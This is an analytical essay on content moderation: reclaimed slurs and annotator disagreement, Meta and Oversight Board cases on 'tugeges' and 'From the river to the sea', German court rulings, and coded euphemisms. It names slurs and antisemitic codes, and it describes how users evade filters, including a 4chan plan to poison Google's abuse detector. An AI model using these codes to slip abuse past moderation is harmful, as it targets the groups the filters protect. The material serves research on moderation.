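Philosophers disagree about how members of a targeted group can use a slur without insulting anyone. Their theories differ on what information a filter would need.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) adopts Robin Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, people use a slur to express pride in belonging to the group it targets, and present it as an acceptable name for the group, as with "queer." In insular reclamation, members use the slur to express fellowship with each other, while still presenting it as an unacceptable name for the group. The N-word is the usual example.

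When pride reclamation succeeds, everyone can use the word, so a platform can take it off the list without knowing who is speaking. It is hard to tell when this has happened. The Oversight Board's 2022 decision discusses the problem that some audiences may still hear a slur whatever the speaker intends. After insular reclamation, the word is still an insult when outsiders use it, so taking it off the list lets abuse through, while keeping it on silences the people who have reclaimed it.

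Claudia Bianchi's *Slurs and appropriation* (2014) compares reclaimed slurs to irony. A person who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour echoes a familiar remark while making clear that they disagree with it. On Bianchi's echoic account, a gay man who greets a friend with a slur echoes people who use it with contempt, in a setting where it is obvious that he rejects their contempt. This account doesn't require the word's meaning to have changed.

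If this is right, software should look for signs that the speaker rejects the contempt. Some posts contain such signs, like the Berlin video's cheerful caption about visibility. A two-word greeting to a friend has none, because the friend already knows what the speaker thinks. The white rapper's verse is an unusual echo, because it repeats another performer's friendly use of a different word.

Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue in *Slurring Words* (2013) that slurs offend because they are prohibited, not because of what they mean. Using one offends the people who care about the prohibition. On this view, a word becomes a slur when people in a position to prohibit it do so, and reclamation exempts members of the group from the prohibition. Lepore's later account traces the offence to a word's spelling or sound, which also leaves meaning out of the explanation.

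This theory comes closest to justifying a slur list. Anderson and Lepore hold that quotation marks don't make a prohibited word acceptable, so a filter that deletes every instance of a word enforces the prohibition against outsiders, including those who only quote it. Meta's advertising rule works like this. But the theory doesn't help a filter that has no information about the speaker, because the exemption applies only to insiders.

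Meta cites political and religious debate as its reason for allowing users to allege that people are mentally ill because of their sexual orientation or gender. A user may post, in polite language, that gay people are mentally ill, while a drag queen who uses a slur about themselves risks losing the post. This apparent inconsistency makes some sense if slurs are prohibited words and the prohibition has nothing to do with their content, but it is hard to defend if slurs are offensive because they express contempt for a group.

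### Asking members of the group

If outsiders can't tell whether a use is acceptable, a platform could ask members of the group. Chance and colleagues tested how well this works for three slurs, which they call the f-word (for gay men), the n-word and the b-word (for women). They selected 100 texts for each slur, mostly from X (formerly Twitter). LGBTQ, Black and women annotators answered questions about a slur their own group had reclaimed, including whether they would want a moderation system to report the text as hate speech. They answered that question twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group, then that the author didn't.

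The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many people took part. Its recruitment paragraph lists nine annotators for the f-word and six for the b-word, but the numbers are reversed everywhere else. The counts of missing answers show that nine people annotated the b-word and six annotated the f-word. There were 5,400 possible answers to the six compulsory questions about the b-word (9 people × 100 texts × 6 questions) and 3,600 for each of the other words (6 × 100 × 6).

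Agreement in the table ranges from 1 (perfect) to below 0, where 0 is no better than chance. The last two columns give the average distance between Perspective's score for an attack on a group and the share of annotators who would report the text.

| Slur | Annotators | Agreement, all questions | Agreement on reporting an insider | Agreement on reporting an outsider | Distance from Perspective, insider | Distance from Perspective, outsider |
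|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 6 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | 6 | 0.06 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| b-word | 9 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The figures for all questions appear to be averages that include an optional question many people skipped. But agreement on whether to report the text, the question that matters most to a platform, was hardly better. The negative figure for the n-word may be misleading, because this measure can fall to around zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer about nearly every text, and most annotators may have wanted to report outsiders who used the word.

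The annotators also couldn't apply Jeshion's distinction between pride reclamation and insular reclamation to these texts. They all gave the same answer for only 3 to 7 per cent of the texts, and that answer was almost always "neither". They never unanimously chose pride or insular reclamation. The distinction may still be correct, but people can't reliably draw it from the words alone, so it is unlikely to help software that has only the words.

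Perspective's scores for the n-word were much closer to what annotators wanted for outsiders than to what they wanted for insiders. It never scored a text containing the word below 0.40, in effect treating every speaker as an outsider. Some of its other errors did not involve reclamation. For example, it gave a high score to a remark about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the British slang for a cigarette is also a slur.

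These results come from a few people recruited through networks for AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that these people represent anyone else. With six annotators, one person's change of mind moves the share who would report a text by 17 percentage points. Still, a platform that hired two or three members of a group to label its data would get answers that depended heavily on whom it hired.

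The interviews suggest one reason. A transgender interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged to gay men who aren't transgender, and saw themselves as an outsider. So knowing that someone is LGBTQ doesn't settle whether a particular slur is theirs to use.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) found much more agreement in an earlier study, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. It was in effect a swap test that kept the words the same and changed the speaker. They turned 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into templates and inserted eight different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5 per cent of the sentences harmful if a member of the group had written them, and 82.4 per cent harmful if an outsider had. Agreement was 0.80 for insiders and 0.60 for outsiders.

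The instructions explain part of this. Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators a definition of harm in which most of the criteria, such as using a slur pejoratively or attacking a minority, applied only to outsiders. With that definition, the annotators were bound to rate insiders as less harmful, and they could agree more easily. Chance and colleagues provided no training and asked what each person would want, so their lower figures probably better reflect what people think when they haven't been given a rule.

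Dorn and colleagues also tested language models that are now obsolete. When the author was assumed to be an insider, only 18 per cent of the sentences GPT-3.5 flagged were harmful, barely more than if it had flagged every sentence. Telling the models that the author was an insider made little difference. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped more, raising the share for Meta's Llama 2 from 19 to 40 per cent. Newer models may do far better, but a platform can use this method only if it knows whether the author is an insider.

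### Guessing who is speaking

Researchers have tried to get that information from users' profiles. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams built software to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ slurs. Five people labelled each of the 4,983 posts, and the majority label became final. In one part of the competition the software received only the post, and in the other it also received the author's profile biography, which was available for Italian and Spanish.

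The scores are averages of two F1 scores, one for reclaimed uses and one for all others, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Annotators' agreement | Best score, post only | Best score, with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 346 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 221 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| English | 1,711 | 147 | 0.16 | 0.64 | not tested |

The English result is poor, since software that never recognised a reclaimed use would score about 0.48. Faulty labels partly explain this. In one English post that the majority labelled as reclaimed, the writer said they used a slur for transgender people only when working on their cars.

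The Italian task was easier because certain words in the test data almost always had the same label, so software could do well by learning which word went with which label. "Forcio", a scrambled spelling of an Italian slur for gay men, appeared only in reclaimed uses, while 451 of the 456 posts with "trans" were labeled as not reclaimed. Many real posts wouldn't follow this pattern. Ferrando and colleagues had also searched for posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow", so the reclaimed uses in their collection may be unusually easy to spot.

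Of the 24 systems tested both with and without users' biographies, 15 did worse with them, and none improved by more than about 0.03. Many profiles contain things like "Music lover" or "Madrid", which are irrelevant to whether the person is reclaiming a slur.

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, used a language model to guess from each post and biography whether the author belonged to or supported the LGBTQ community. They trained a second model on these guesses and combined it with one that detected reclaimed slurs. The combination did no better than an ordinary detector given the same text. On their development data, it scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for the ordinary detector, and neither difference was statistically significant.

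They acknowledge that profiling users in this way raises problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping, and Tedeschini and Fasulo warn on their project page against using the system to identify anyone. A platform would find it hard to follow that warning, because to apply the exception it would have to act on a guess about a particular person's sexuality. Its records would amount to a list of users who are probably gay. Some of them will live in countries that punish homosexuality, and others won't have told their families. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities because it supports surveillance.

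Guesses about whether an author belongs to the group would often be wrong as well. In *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025), 33 volunteers labelled sentences containing queer slang. They mostly agreed with the lead researcher about what the slang meant (0.79) and whether a sentence was harmful (0.66), but much less about whether the author belonged to the group (0.22). Someone who wanted to abuse gay people could also add a rainbow flag to their profile so that the software would treat them as an insider.

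Letting speakers explain themselves intrudes less on their privacy, because they choose what to reveal. The Oversight Board has recommended that users be able to say in an appeal that an exception covers their post, and that human reviewers prioritize these appeals. Meta now lets users add context to an appeal, but in mid-2025 it was still considering whether to give these appeals priority. Some users will lie, and an honest user's post still stays down until someone reads the appeal. The Greek and Turkish speakers accurately explained in their appeals what they were doing, but Meta changed its mind only when the Board asked.

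### "Tugeges"

A slur list can also be wrong about a word no matter who uses it. During Kenya's 2022 general election, people widely used "tugeges" to describe voters from the Kikuyu, the country's largest ethnic group, who they thought were voting without considering the consequences. The word comes from a Kikuyu term for someone so confused that they stare vacantly. Meta added it to its slur list for Swahili markets in January 2024 and defined it as "retarded Kikuyu".

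About a year later, Rigathi Gachagua, a Kikuyu politician and former deputy president, supported Raila Odinga's campaign to become African Union chairperson. A Facebook user posted that Gachagua only wanted to become popular with the Luo, Odinga's ethnic group. Another user mocked the post and dismissed Gachagua's statement as meant for his supporters, whom the user called "tugeges".

Meta's software removed the comment and gave the user a strike, a mark against the account. The enforcement changes of January 2025 made no difference, because Meta was still searching for slurs automatically in Kenya ahead of the 2027 election. It did so because violence after an earlier election had killed about 1,200 people, and ethnic hate speech was one of the causes. A human reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. This was correct under the rules, because the word was on the list and none of the exceptions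 applied.

In June 2025 the Board asked Meta why the word was on the list. Meta investigated, found that people now also used the word to criticise politicians for their political role, and took it off the list in July (the Oversight Board's *Excessive Ban Suppressed Kenyan Political Speech* gives June). Meta restored the comment on 23 July, five months after the user posted it. Meta's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) dates the Board's decision to 9 December.

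The Oversight Board accepted that "tugeges" could have qualified as a slur in 2022. But it found that by 2025 many Kenyans used the word for anyone who followed a politician blindly, regardless of ethnicity, and that other Kenyan languages had equivalent words. The Board concluded that the word no longer met Meta's definition of a slur when the user posted the comment, and arguably already didn't in January 2024, when Meta added it to its list.

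One could object that a word can insult a group even when the speaker applies it to someone or something else, as happens with "That's so gay". Meta held in an earlier version of the policy, preserved in its change log, that slurs intimidate and exclude people even when the person they are aimed at doesn't belong to the group. The commenter was also talking about Gachagua's supporters, many of whom are Kikuyu. In June 2024 Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission, which works to prevent ethnic conflict, had asked people not to use the word for political opponents because it "dehumanizes people".

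The objection depends on whether Kenyans still connect the word with the Kikuyu. The Board's experts thought that the connection had weakened, and the commission itself hadn't put the word in its lexicon of hate speech. That is fairly good evidence against a ban, though neither the Board nor Meta published a count of how people were using the word. "Tugeges" can still be an ethnic insult in some posts, but a ban on the word also removes the posts where it isn't one.

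The case is a problem for anyone who would refuse a phrase because of its usage history, since people's usage can keep changing after the phrase goes on a list. Staff who judge a word by how people used it during an election may record a meaning that lasts only as long as the campaign. An annual audit should catch this, but the 2025 audit of the Swahili list began only after the Board's questions had led Meta to delete the word. It would be safer for each entry to expire after a fixed period unless a new sample of posts showed that most uses were still hostile. Meta could shorten the period for words that first became common in an election.

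The Board instead recommended that Meta warn users that a post may break the rules and let them change it, as it had in an earlier case about protests in Russia. Meta replied that it already does something comparable. Users can erase a first strike by completing a short educational programme, and Instagram may notify people whose comments others have reported. Over 80 per cent of those who start the programme finish it. The programme may help people who didn't know the rules, but the Kenyan user's comment should not have counted as a violation, and educating users would not have corrected Meta's outdated understanding of the word.

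## "From the river to the sea": one slogan with rival histories

Kenyans seem to have drifted away from the ethnic meaning of "tugeges", but large groups of people sincerely give "From the river to the sea" opposed meanings at the same time. The river is the Jordan, the sea is the Mediterranean, and the land between them contains Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. Protesters usually add "Palestine will be free".

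### Who has used the words

The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024) traces the phrase to Palestinian protest in the late 1940s, when the United Nations planned to partition Palestine. The Palestine Liberation Organization, a mostly secular alliance of nationalist groups, adopted it in the 1960s to demand a single state across the whole area.

Hamas, the Islamist movement that led the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, adopted the phrase much later. Its 1988 charter called for Israel's destruction. A second document, from 2017, demands the "full and complete liberation of Palestine, from the river to the sea". In the same article of that document, Hamas said it could accept a Palestinian state within the 1967 borders without giving up its claim to the rest of the land.

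Israeli politics has a similar phrase. Likud, now Israel's ruling party, declared in its 1977 platform, "Between the Sea and the Jordan there will only be Israeli sovereignty."

Many people who chant the Palestinian slogan mean that Palestinians should have equal rights and govern themselves wherever they live in that territory. About half of the world's 14.6 million Palestinians live in Israel or under Israeli occupation, so a slogan about the West Bank and Gaza alone would leave out those in Israel. Some of these speakers want one state for both peoples, some want two states, and some want refugees to be able to return. Others are only naming a place and its people. They find it insulting to be told they are calling for genocide, and some attribute the accusation to Islamophobia.

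Many Jews hear the slogan as a demand that the only Jewish state should disappear, along with the Jews who live there. Hamas has used the phrase to express that aim, and another version ends "Palestine will be Arab". Those who hear it this way see the attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, as an attempt to carry the slogan out. In April 2024, the US House of Representatives voted 377 to 44 to condemn the phrase as "an antisemitic call to arms".

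### Three posts on Facebook

The Board's decision concerns three items from November 2023. One was a comment on a video, in which a user wrote the phrase as a hashtag next to "#DefundIsrael" and hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag. The comment had about 3,000 views, and four people reported it.

Another user posted an image in which floating slices of watermelon spelled out the full slogan. Watermelon has the colours of the Palestinian flag and is a common symbol of support for Palestinians. The post had about 8 million views, and 937 people reported it.

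In the last item, a Facebook page reshared a statement by a Canadian community organisation. The statement condemned "Zionist Israeli occupiers", expressed solidarity with Palestinian Muslims, Christians and anti-Zionist Jews, and ended with the phrase. Only one person reported the post.

Meta left everything up, and the Board unanimously agreed that none of the three broke the rules. Its members disagreed about the phrase itself.

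The majority tested the phrase against three of Meta's policies. The hate speech policy prohibits calls for violence against a group or for its exclusion. The violence policy applies only when a post contains both a threat and a target. The policy on dangerous organisations prohibits posts that glorify Hamas. The majority held that the phrase alone doesn't violate any of these policies, because people use it with such different intentions. A post that adds "go back to Poland", or a picture of a paraglider like those the attackers used, may well break a rule, but Meta would then be removing it for the addition.

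The majority also ruled out milder measures. It said Meta shouldn't even use the phrase to flag posts for review, because this would hinder political speech too much. That is harder to accept, since a reviewer who can see the whole post may leave it up. But the majority had practical reasons to distrust the process. Earlier in the war, Meta had lowered the confidence thresholds its software had to meet before removing a post, and the reviewer of the Argentine poem saw only one of the eight images.

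### Who has to explain

A minority of the Board wanted the opposite default, with Meta presuming that the phrase glorifies Hamas and removing it unless there were clear signals that the user didn't endorse Hamas or the attack. These members accepted that the phrase had been ambiguous for decades, but thought 7 October had ended the ambiguity because a designated terrorist organisation had just acted on the programme containing the phrase.

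Both camps would remove a post that praises the attack and keep one that plainly rejects it. They disagree only about posts whose context doesn't show whether they are hostile. The majority would keep such a post unless the person who wants it removed shows that it is hostile, while the minority would remove it unless the person who wrote it shows that it isn't.

The minority's rule could be much stricter or much weaker than it sounds, depending on what counts as a clear signal. The minority agreed that the watermelon post contained one, although the user had added no caption. If an image like that is enough, most users could satisfy the rule without trying, and so could an admirer of Hamas. If Meta required an explicit statement against Hamas, the rule would actually restrict use of the slogan, but someone mourning relatives in Gaza would have to denounce Hamas before using an old slogan.

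The majority objected that presuming people who use the phrase support terrorists endangers campaigners and charities. Some members replied that asking where a phrase comes from is different from calling the person who posts it a terrorist. They are right about what the rule would mean, but a user whose post is removed under a policy on dangerous organisations may not see the difference.

A critic quoted in Israel Hayom (2024) put the case for the presumption more bluntly: "If you didn't mean harm, you'd use a different phrase." The argument holds only if speakers know how others hear the words and have an equally good substitute. People who sincerely said "It's okay to be white" could easily find one because they had little attachment to the exact wording. Palestinians used "From the river to the sea" for decades before Hamas existed, so they would lose more by replacing it. Still, someone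 who chants it outside a synagogue, knowing that the Jewish neighbours who worship there hear a threat, gives them some reason to suspect ill will.

A presumption is only as good as the estimate behind it, and nobody knows what share of people who post the bare phrase support Hamas. Researchers working for the Board counted its appearances on large public Facebook pages, groups and accounts:

| Language | Six months before 7 October 2023 | 7 October 2023 to 23 March 2024 |
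|---|---|---|
| English | 1,400 | 82,082 |
| Arabic | 1,600 | 2,880 |

Use of the phrase in English rose almost sixtyfold. The posts the researchers found drew attention to the war's effect on Palestinians, called for a ceasefire or celebrated Palestinian rights. None explicitly supported the attack or called for the death of Jews. Under Henderson and McCready's theory of dog whistles, so many new users with other aims would make the phrase a weaker sign of support for Hamas. The minority thought the opposite had happened.

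But the researchers could see only the posts that Meta had left up. If Meta had already deleted those that praised Hamas, the rest would look peaceful whatever the original mix was. Meta's staff checked posts that used the phrase as a hashtag and found that only "a handful" broke the rules, all for reasons other than the phrase itself. Meta gave the Board no figures on the posts it had removed, and hadn't studied how common the different uses were. So neither the majority nor the minority had the evidence to show whether hostile uses were rare or typical.

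### What German courts asked

Courts have mostly been reluctant to find that the words themselves incite violence. When Prague tried to ban a demonstration because of the slogan, a court overturned the ban. An administrative court in Münster, Germany, held that the phrase alone couldn't count as incitement because it has several meanings.

German prosecutors can use a different law, Section 86a of the Criminal Code, which punishes the public use of symbols of banned and terrorist organisations. The Interior Ministry banned Hamas on 2 November 2023 and listed the slogan among the group's symbols. At the request of German authorities, Meta has blocked some posts containing the slogan for users in Germany.

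The difference between the two kinds of law matters because a rule that protects free speech applies to only one of them. Kolter (2024), in *Appeal filed against Berlin court verdict*, explains that a German court can't convict someone for an ambiguous statement if a lawful reading is conceivable in the context and not completely remote. Judges don't apply this test to a swastika or consider what the person displaying it wanted to express, because the Nazi party made the symbol its own.

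In November 2024 the Berlin Regional Court treated the slogan the same way and fined a woman who had shared it twice on Instagram. It relied on a 2008 judgment about the Celtic cross, a medieval symbol that a banned far-right party had used. In that case the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, held that an organisation can make a symbol its own through constant use, even if other people use it innocently.

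The Mannheim Regional Court had considered the same judgment six months earlier and reached the opposite result in a case about a placard at a rally. It gave three reasons:

- "From the river to the sea" describes a territory and isn't a rallying cry in the legal sense.
- The protest slogan differs from the text of the Hamas document, which doesn't contain "Palestine will be free" in the relevant passage. The Arabic version reads "from its river to its sea".
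- The law doesn't cover uses that clearly don't conflict with its purpose, which is to keep the symbols of such organisations out of public life.

Kai Ambos, a criminal law scholar in Göttingen, found this decision convincing. Kolter is more cautious, but doubts that judges can avoid interpreting an alleged symbol when it is a sentence, at least unless it matches the organisation's wording exactly.

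The Berlin defendant was easy to convict because her Instagram profile was called "Hamas Lounge" and she had posted admiring comments on a photograph of a spokesman for Hamas's armed wing. The Board's majority would have accepted the removal of her posts. Verfassungsblog's *Mehrdeutige Wortfolge, pauschale Kriminalisierung* (2025) criticises the court for going beyond her case and criminalising the words in general, even when used by people with no connection to Hamas.

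#### The 2017 document as evidence

Several later courts followed Berlin. In November 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf considered the case of a woman whose placard had the full slogan on the front and a reference to the constitutional right to free expression on the back. According to SATL's *OLG Düsseldorf* (2025), an entry in a database of court decisions, the judges held that the slogan was a symbol of Hamas and that its use by others was irrelevant.

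In December the Berlin Regional Court convicted a man who had led the chant at a demonstration. He had also posted images of the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group that grew out of Fatah, Hamas's political rival. The court still treated the chant as a Hamas symbol because Hamas had adopted the wording in 2017, according to SATL's *Landgericht Berlin I* (2025).

Berlin's highest criminal court, the Kammergericht, agreed in January 2026. It overturned a lower court's acquittal of a protester, which was based partly on the ambiguity of the context, and ordered a new trial. According to SATL's *Kammergericht Berlin* (2026), the court held that Hamas had made the English slogan its own by formally adopting it in the document.

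These courts therefore accepted one text as nearly sufficient evidence, without requiring a count of who uses the phrase, a survey of what hearers understand, or proof of what the defendant believed. The text is weaker evidence than the summaries suggest, because the passage that courts usually cite contains only the geographical half of the slogan. The 2008 judgment also referred to constant use, which one document doesn't show. In a parliamentary question reproduced in the Bundesregierung's *Strafrechtliche Verfolgung von Wortfolgen* (2026), the opposition party Die Linke cited a police expert who had found no proof that Hamas used the phrase regularly. That finding would matter a great deal if the test were constant use, but hardly at all if formal adoption were enough.

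Under the adoption test, Hamas could adopt a slogan in a single document after its rivals had used it for half a century, and German courts would then treat the slogan as belonging to Hamas.

#### Silence again

Administrative courts, which decide whether the authorities may ban a slogan from a demonstration, have split much as the Oversight Board did. Kolter reports that Hesse's highest administrative court requires a clearly recognisable link to Hamas's ideology for the slogan to be punishable. Bavaria's expects the police to give some evidence that the demonstrators are close to Hamas. Courts in Bremen and Baden-Württemberg instead treat the slogan as punishable unless there are exceptional signs that the speaker has nothing to do with Hamas. A lower court in Bremen upheld a ban on the slogan in late 2025 (Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, *Verbot der Parole „From the river to the sea“ auf einer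 Versammlung*, 2025).

A Berlin case most clearly tested the argument that 7 October settled the slogan's meaning. A woman chanted it outside a school four days after the attack, and a court convicted her of condoning the attack. The judge thought it was too soon afterwards for any peaceful reading. The activist site The Left Berlin reported in *"From the River to the Sea" defendant acquitted* (2026) that a higher court acquitted her in March 2026.

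The Federal Court of Justice appears not to have settled whether the slogan is a Hamas symbol. The woman convicted in 2024 appealed to that court, but Particle.news' *Berlin Court Convicts Man Over 'From the River to the Sea' Chant* describes her conviction as final and reports that the man convicted in December 2025 planned to appeal. Trials continue. Unsere Zeit's *Närrische „Düsseldorfer Linie“ wird exekutiert* (2026), a Communist Party newspaper article that sides with the defendant, describes a hearing in Düsseldorf on 11 November 2026. The judge had suggested dropping the case, but the prosecutors had refused.

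### Would the same rule cover Likud's sentence?

Likud's sentence differs from the Palestinian slogan in several words, so the two aren't quite a minimal pair. Likud's is also more explicit. "Only Israeli sovereignty" excludes a Palestinian state, while "Palestine will be free" leaves open whether Israel would continue to exist. A rule that presumed the worst of any claim to the whole territory would therefore flag Likud's sentence more easily. Some Palestinians already hear it as a plan to deny them a state and expel them, and cite recent statements against Palestinian statehood by Benjamin Netanyahu, Likud's leader.

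Defenders of the minority's presumption can answer that their rule applies to phrases from the programme of any designated terrorist organisation, including a Jewish one, regardless of what territory the phrases claim. Likud is a legal party that competes in elections. Someone who quotes its platform may hold a view that many people find unjust, but a reader has no reason to infer that they are applauding a massacre.

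Germany's law on symbols can permit a more hostile slogan and punish a vaguer one, because it depends on who adopted the words. In one case, reported in Daily Sabah's *German court says it's legal to question Israel's right to exist*, a court lifted a police ban on the slogan "There is only one state – Palestine 48" because it had no concrete connection to Hamas. The "48" refers to the year Israel was founded, so this slogan rejects Israel more plainly than "From the river to the sea" does. The court couldn't decide in the same summary proceedings whether that better-known phrase was legal.

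Critics can reply that the presumption is neutral only in form. Governments and companies decide which organisations to designate, and they rarely designate a state or its ruling party, however many people it kills. By July 2024 Israel's campaign in Gaza had killed more than 39,000 people. A Palestinian who reads "only Israeli sovereignty" under a photograph of a destroyed street also has grounds for fear, so if the presumption exists to protect frightened hearers, it has to protect both groups.

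The critics are right that the rule's defenders can't use both justifications. The fear that listeners feel supports a presumption against both phrases. Hamas's designation supports a presumption against only one, but then the rule needs evidence that people who post the slogan alone are endorsing Hamas. Neither the Board nor the German courts had that evidence. Without it, the majority's default is better for a platform, because it leaves both phrases up when they stand alone, allows Meta to remove either when the user adds a threat, and doesn't require anyone to decide that the two mean the same thing.

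A proposed German law may make the question harder. The state of Hesse wants to make it a crime, under certain conditions, to deny Israel's right to exist, and it renewed its proposal in October 2026 despite constitutional doubts (n-tv, *Neuer Vorstoß*, 2026). Prosecutors would no longer have to show that a slogan belongs to Hamas, but they would have to show what it means, and judges would again have to look for a lawful reading. The law would not cover a person who quoted Likud's platform to deny Palestinians a state.

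## Euphemisms adopted to get past filters

A coded euphemism arises when people replace a word because a platform filters it, or because they think it does. The filter therefore helps create the usage history that somebody may later cite as a reason to filter the substitute as well. By contrast, protesters had used "From the river to the sea" for decades before any platform had to rule on it.

### Three substitutes and three motives

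"Unalive" stands in for words such as "dead", "kill" and "suicide". According to The Washington Post's *Internet 'algospeak' is changing our language in real time* (2022), young people talked about "becoming unalive" to discuss suicide frankly without TikTok penalising their videos. People discuss suicide online for very different reasons. In *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok*, Grant-Allen, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed 188 popular videos posted under plain and disguised hashtags. They found despair, grief and encouragement to recover, but also videos that glamorised self-harm. One video discouraging self-harm warned of "accidental unalive".

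Google had announced software that would learn to recognise abuse. In a thread on 22 September 2016, users of /pol/, 4chan's politics board, proposed to "poison" it by replacing ethnic slurs with company names, such as "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews (*Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, 2016). The software would then either miss the abuse or learn to flag the word "Google".

In "Have a Totally Joyful Day", the last three words stand for "Total Jew Death". ADL's *TND and TKD* traces the phrase to slogans from the late 2010s that called for the "total death" of a group. People shortened these slogans to initials, partly to avoid moderation, and then made up cheerful phrases with the same initials. Some users also find it funny to post a threat that looks like a greeting. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Hate Speech in Disguise* reports that the phrase appears in comments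 to Jewish influencers.

### A filter, or a rumour of one

Some filtering is easy to observe. Haime and Biddle (2025), in *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms*, searched for suicide and self-harm terms on Instagram, TikTok and Tumblr. All three offered sources of help instead of posts.

More often, users have to guess. A creator whose video attracts few viewers can't tell whether it "upset the algorithms" or was just bad, as The Star's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) points out.

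Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, looked for altered words in the captions of 200,913 Chinese-language videos that retell film plots, from 96 YouTube channels. Most of the channels also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80 per cent of the channels altered some words, and 15 per cent of the videos contained an altered word. Creators altered words about killing most often, but even those only 5.5 per cent of the time. Zhao counted just one kind of alteration, so the true figures are higher. But film plots are full of violence, and other kinds of video probably need fewer altered words.

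A vice-president of Douyin has said that its restrictions on wording apply only to e-commerce, and that some supposedly sensitive words are "just rumors being spread around". Creators have some reason to doubt this, since Chinese platforms must also enforce government censorship. But creators don't seem to know where the limits are. Zhao ran a sample of captions through two commercial programs that warn about risky words. Together they flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, and flagged far more words that creators had left alone.

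Zhao concludes that people's beliefs about moderation shape their use of euphemisms more than the actual rules do. If that's right, people will keep using euphemisms after a platform relaxes a filter unless they hear about the change and believe it.

### People with nothing to hide

In the summer of 2022, 19 TikTok creators from the United States, Britain and Canada explained in interviews why they used substitutes for certain words. One made educational videos about sexual assault. TikTok had removed one of these videos for harassment or bullying after the creator wrote the word "harassment" in it, and the creator believed it had removed another for mentioning Nazis. TikTok had also removed a sex educator's anatomical diagram while leaving up explicit videos by other people. Several creators thought TikTok was biased against gay or Black users.

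These are the creators' own explanations of TikTok's decisions, and some may be wrong. The interviewers also avoided people whose videos showed violence or extremism, so the interviews show that some creators have harmless motives, but not how common those motives are.

Substitute words cause problems even when they get past filters. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, found that they help creators avoid penalties but often get in the way of making good videos. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* describes a more serious problem with disguising advice on reducing the harm from drugs. The advice may be unclear, or the people who need it may never find it.

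### How a substitute spreads

The company-names campaign shows how fast this can happen. On the day of the thread, "google" appeared on /pol/ at more than five times its normal rate, and "Skype" at almost twice. By 26 September the burst had died down, although both words remained somewhat more common than before. Users kept using the slurs about as often as ever.

By one measure, the campaign barely reached Twitter. On its busiest day there, its most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of the 3 million tweets in a 1 per cent sample, which suggests about 500 tweets in all. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* contrasts this with the amount of press coverage.

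However, searching by hashtag misses anyone who used the code words without one. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, searched for the code words themselves and found 1,048 hateful tweets. They link a peak in use around 4 October to the second presidential debate, but the debate took place on 9 October. The Telegraph had published an article about the code words on 3 October, so the press may have helped to spread them.

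The evidence for "Totally Joyful Day" is weaker. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate reports that posts containing the phrase and similar codes rose by 400 per cent after the attack of 7 October 2023. The starting number may have been very small, and some of the posts may have been warnings about the code.

### The filter catches up

The linguist Gretchen McCulloch told The Washington Post that the contest between users and filters "turns into a game of whack-a-mole". Much of the evidence that filters start to catch substitutes is users' suspicion, but the researchers who ran the 2022 interviews also searched TikTok for 70 known substitutes. Three of the searches returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a helpline number.

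Haime and Biddle found that searching for the plain word for suicide brought up a helpline, but every platform they tested still returned results for at least one substitute related to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. On Instagram, TikTok and Tumblr, searches for these substitutes led to more graphic and harmful posts, and to further coded hashtags.

Haime and Biddle also tested Tellmi, a small mental health app for young people that is moderated entirely by humans. Users could discuss suicide in plain words, and searches for both plain and coded terms found no harmful posts. But nobody could post between 11 pm and 8.30 am, when the moderators were off duty, and a platform the size of TikTok would find it hard to impose the same restriction.

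### Who gets caught

Once a filter flags a substitute word, it can also catch people who use the word in its ordinary sense. Magu and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the two uses of the company names and other code words. They labelled 1,999 tweets, counting a tweet as hateful only if it used a code word to attack a group. A tweet telling a racist that people now understood the code was therefore not counted as hateful.

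The classifier was right 79.4 per cent of the time. It missed 175 of the 1,048 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 236 of the 951 harmless ones. The wrong flags matter more here, because hardly anyone who writes "Skype" is talking about Jews. If one in a hundred tweets containing a code word were hateful, this classifier would wrongly flag about 30 tweets for each hateful one it caught.

Magu and colleagues also used their classifier to list people who had posted at least four flagged tweets as potential aggressors. At the same error rate, someone who tweeted sixteen times about calling their mother on Skype would be wrongly flagged about four times. The classifier only checked which common words a tweet contained, and a current language model would do far better on a sentence like that.

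People caught this way may also need substitutes. Twitch treats "cracker" as a slur, and a community manager told The Washington Post that streamers now have to say "saltines" when they mean actual crackers.

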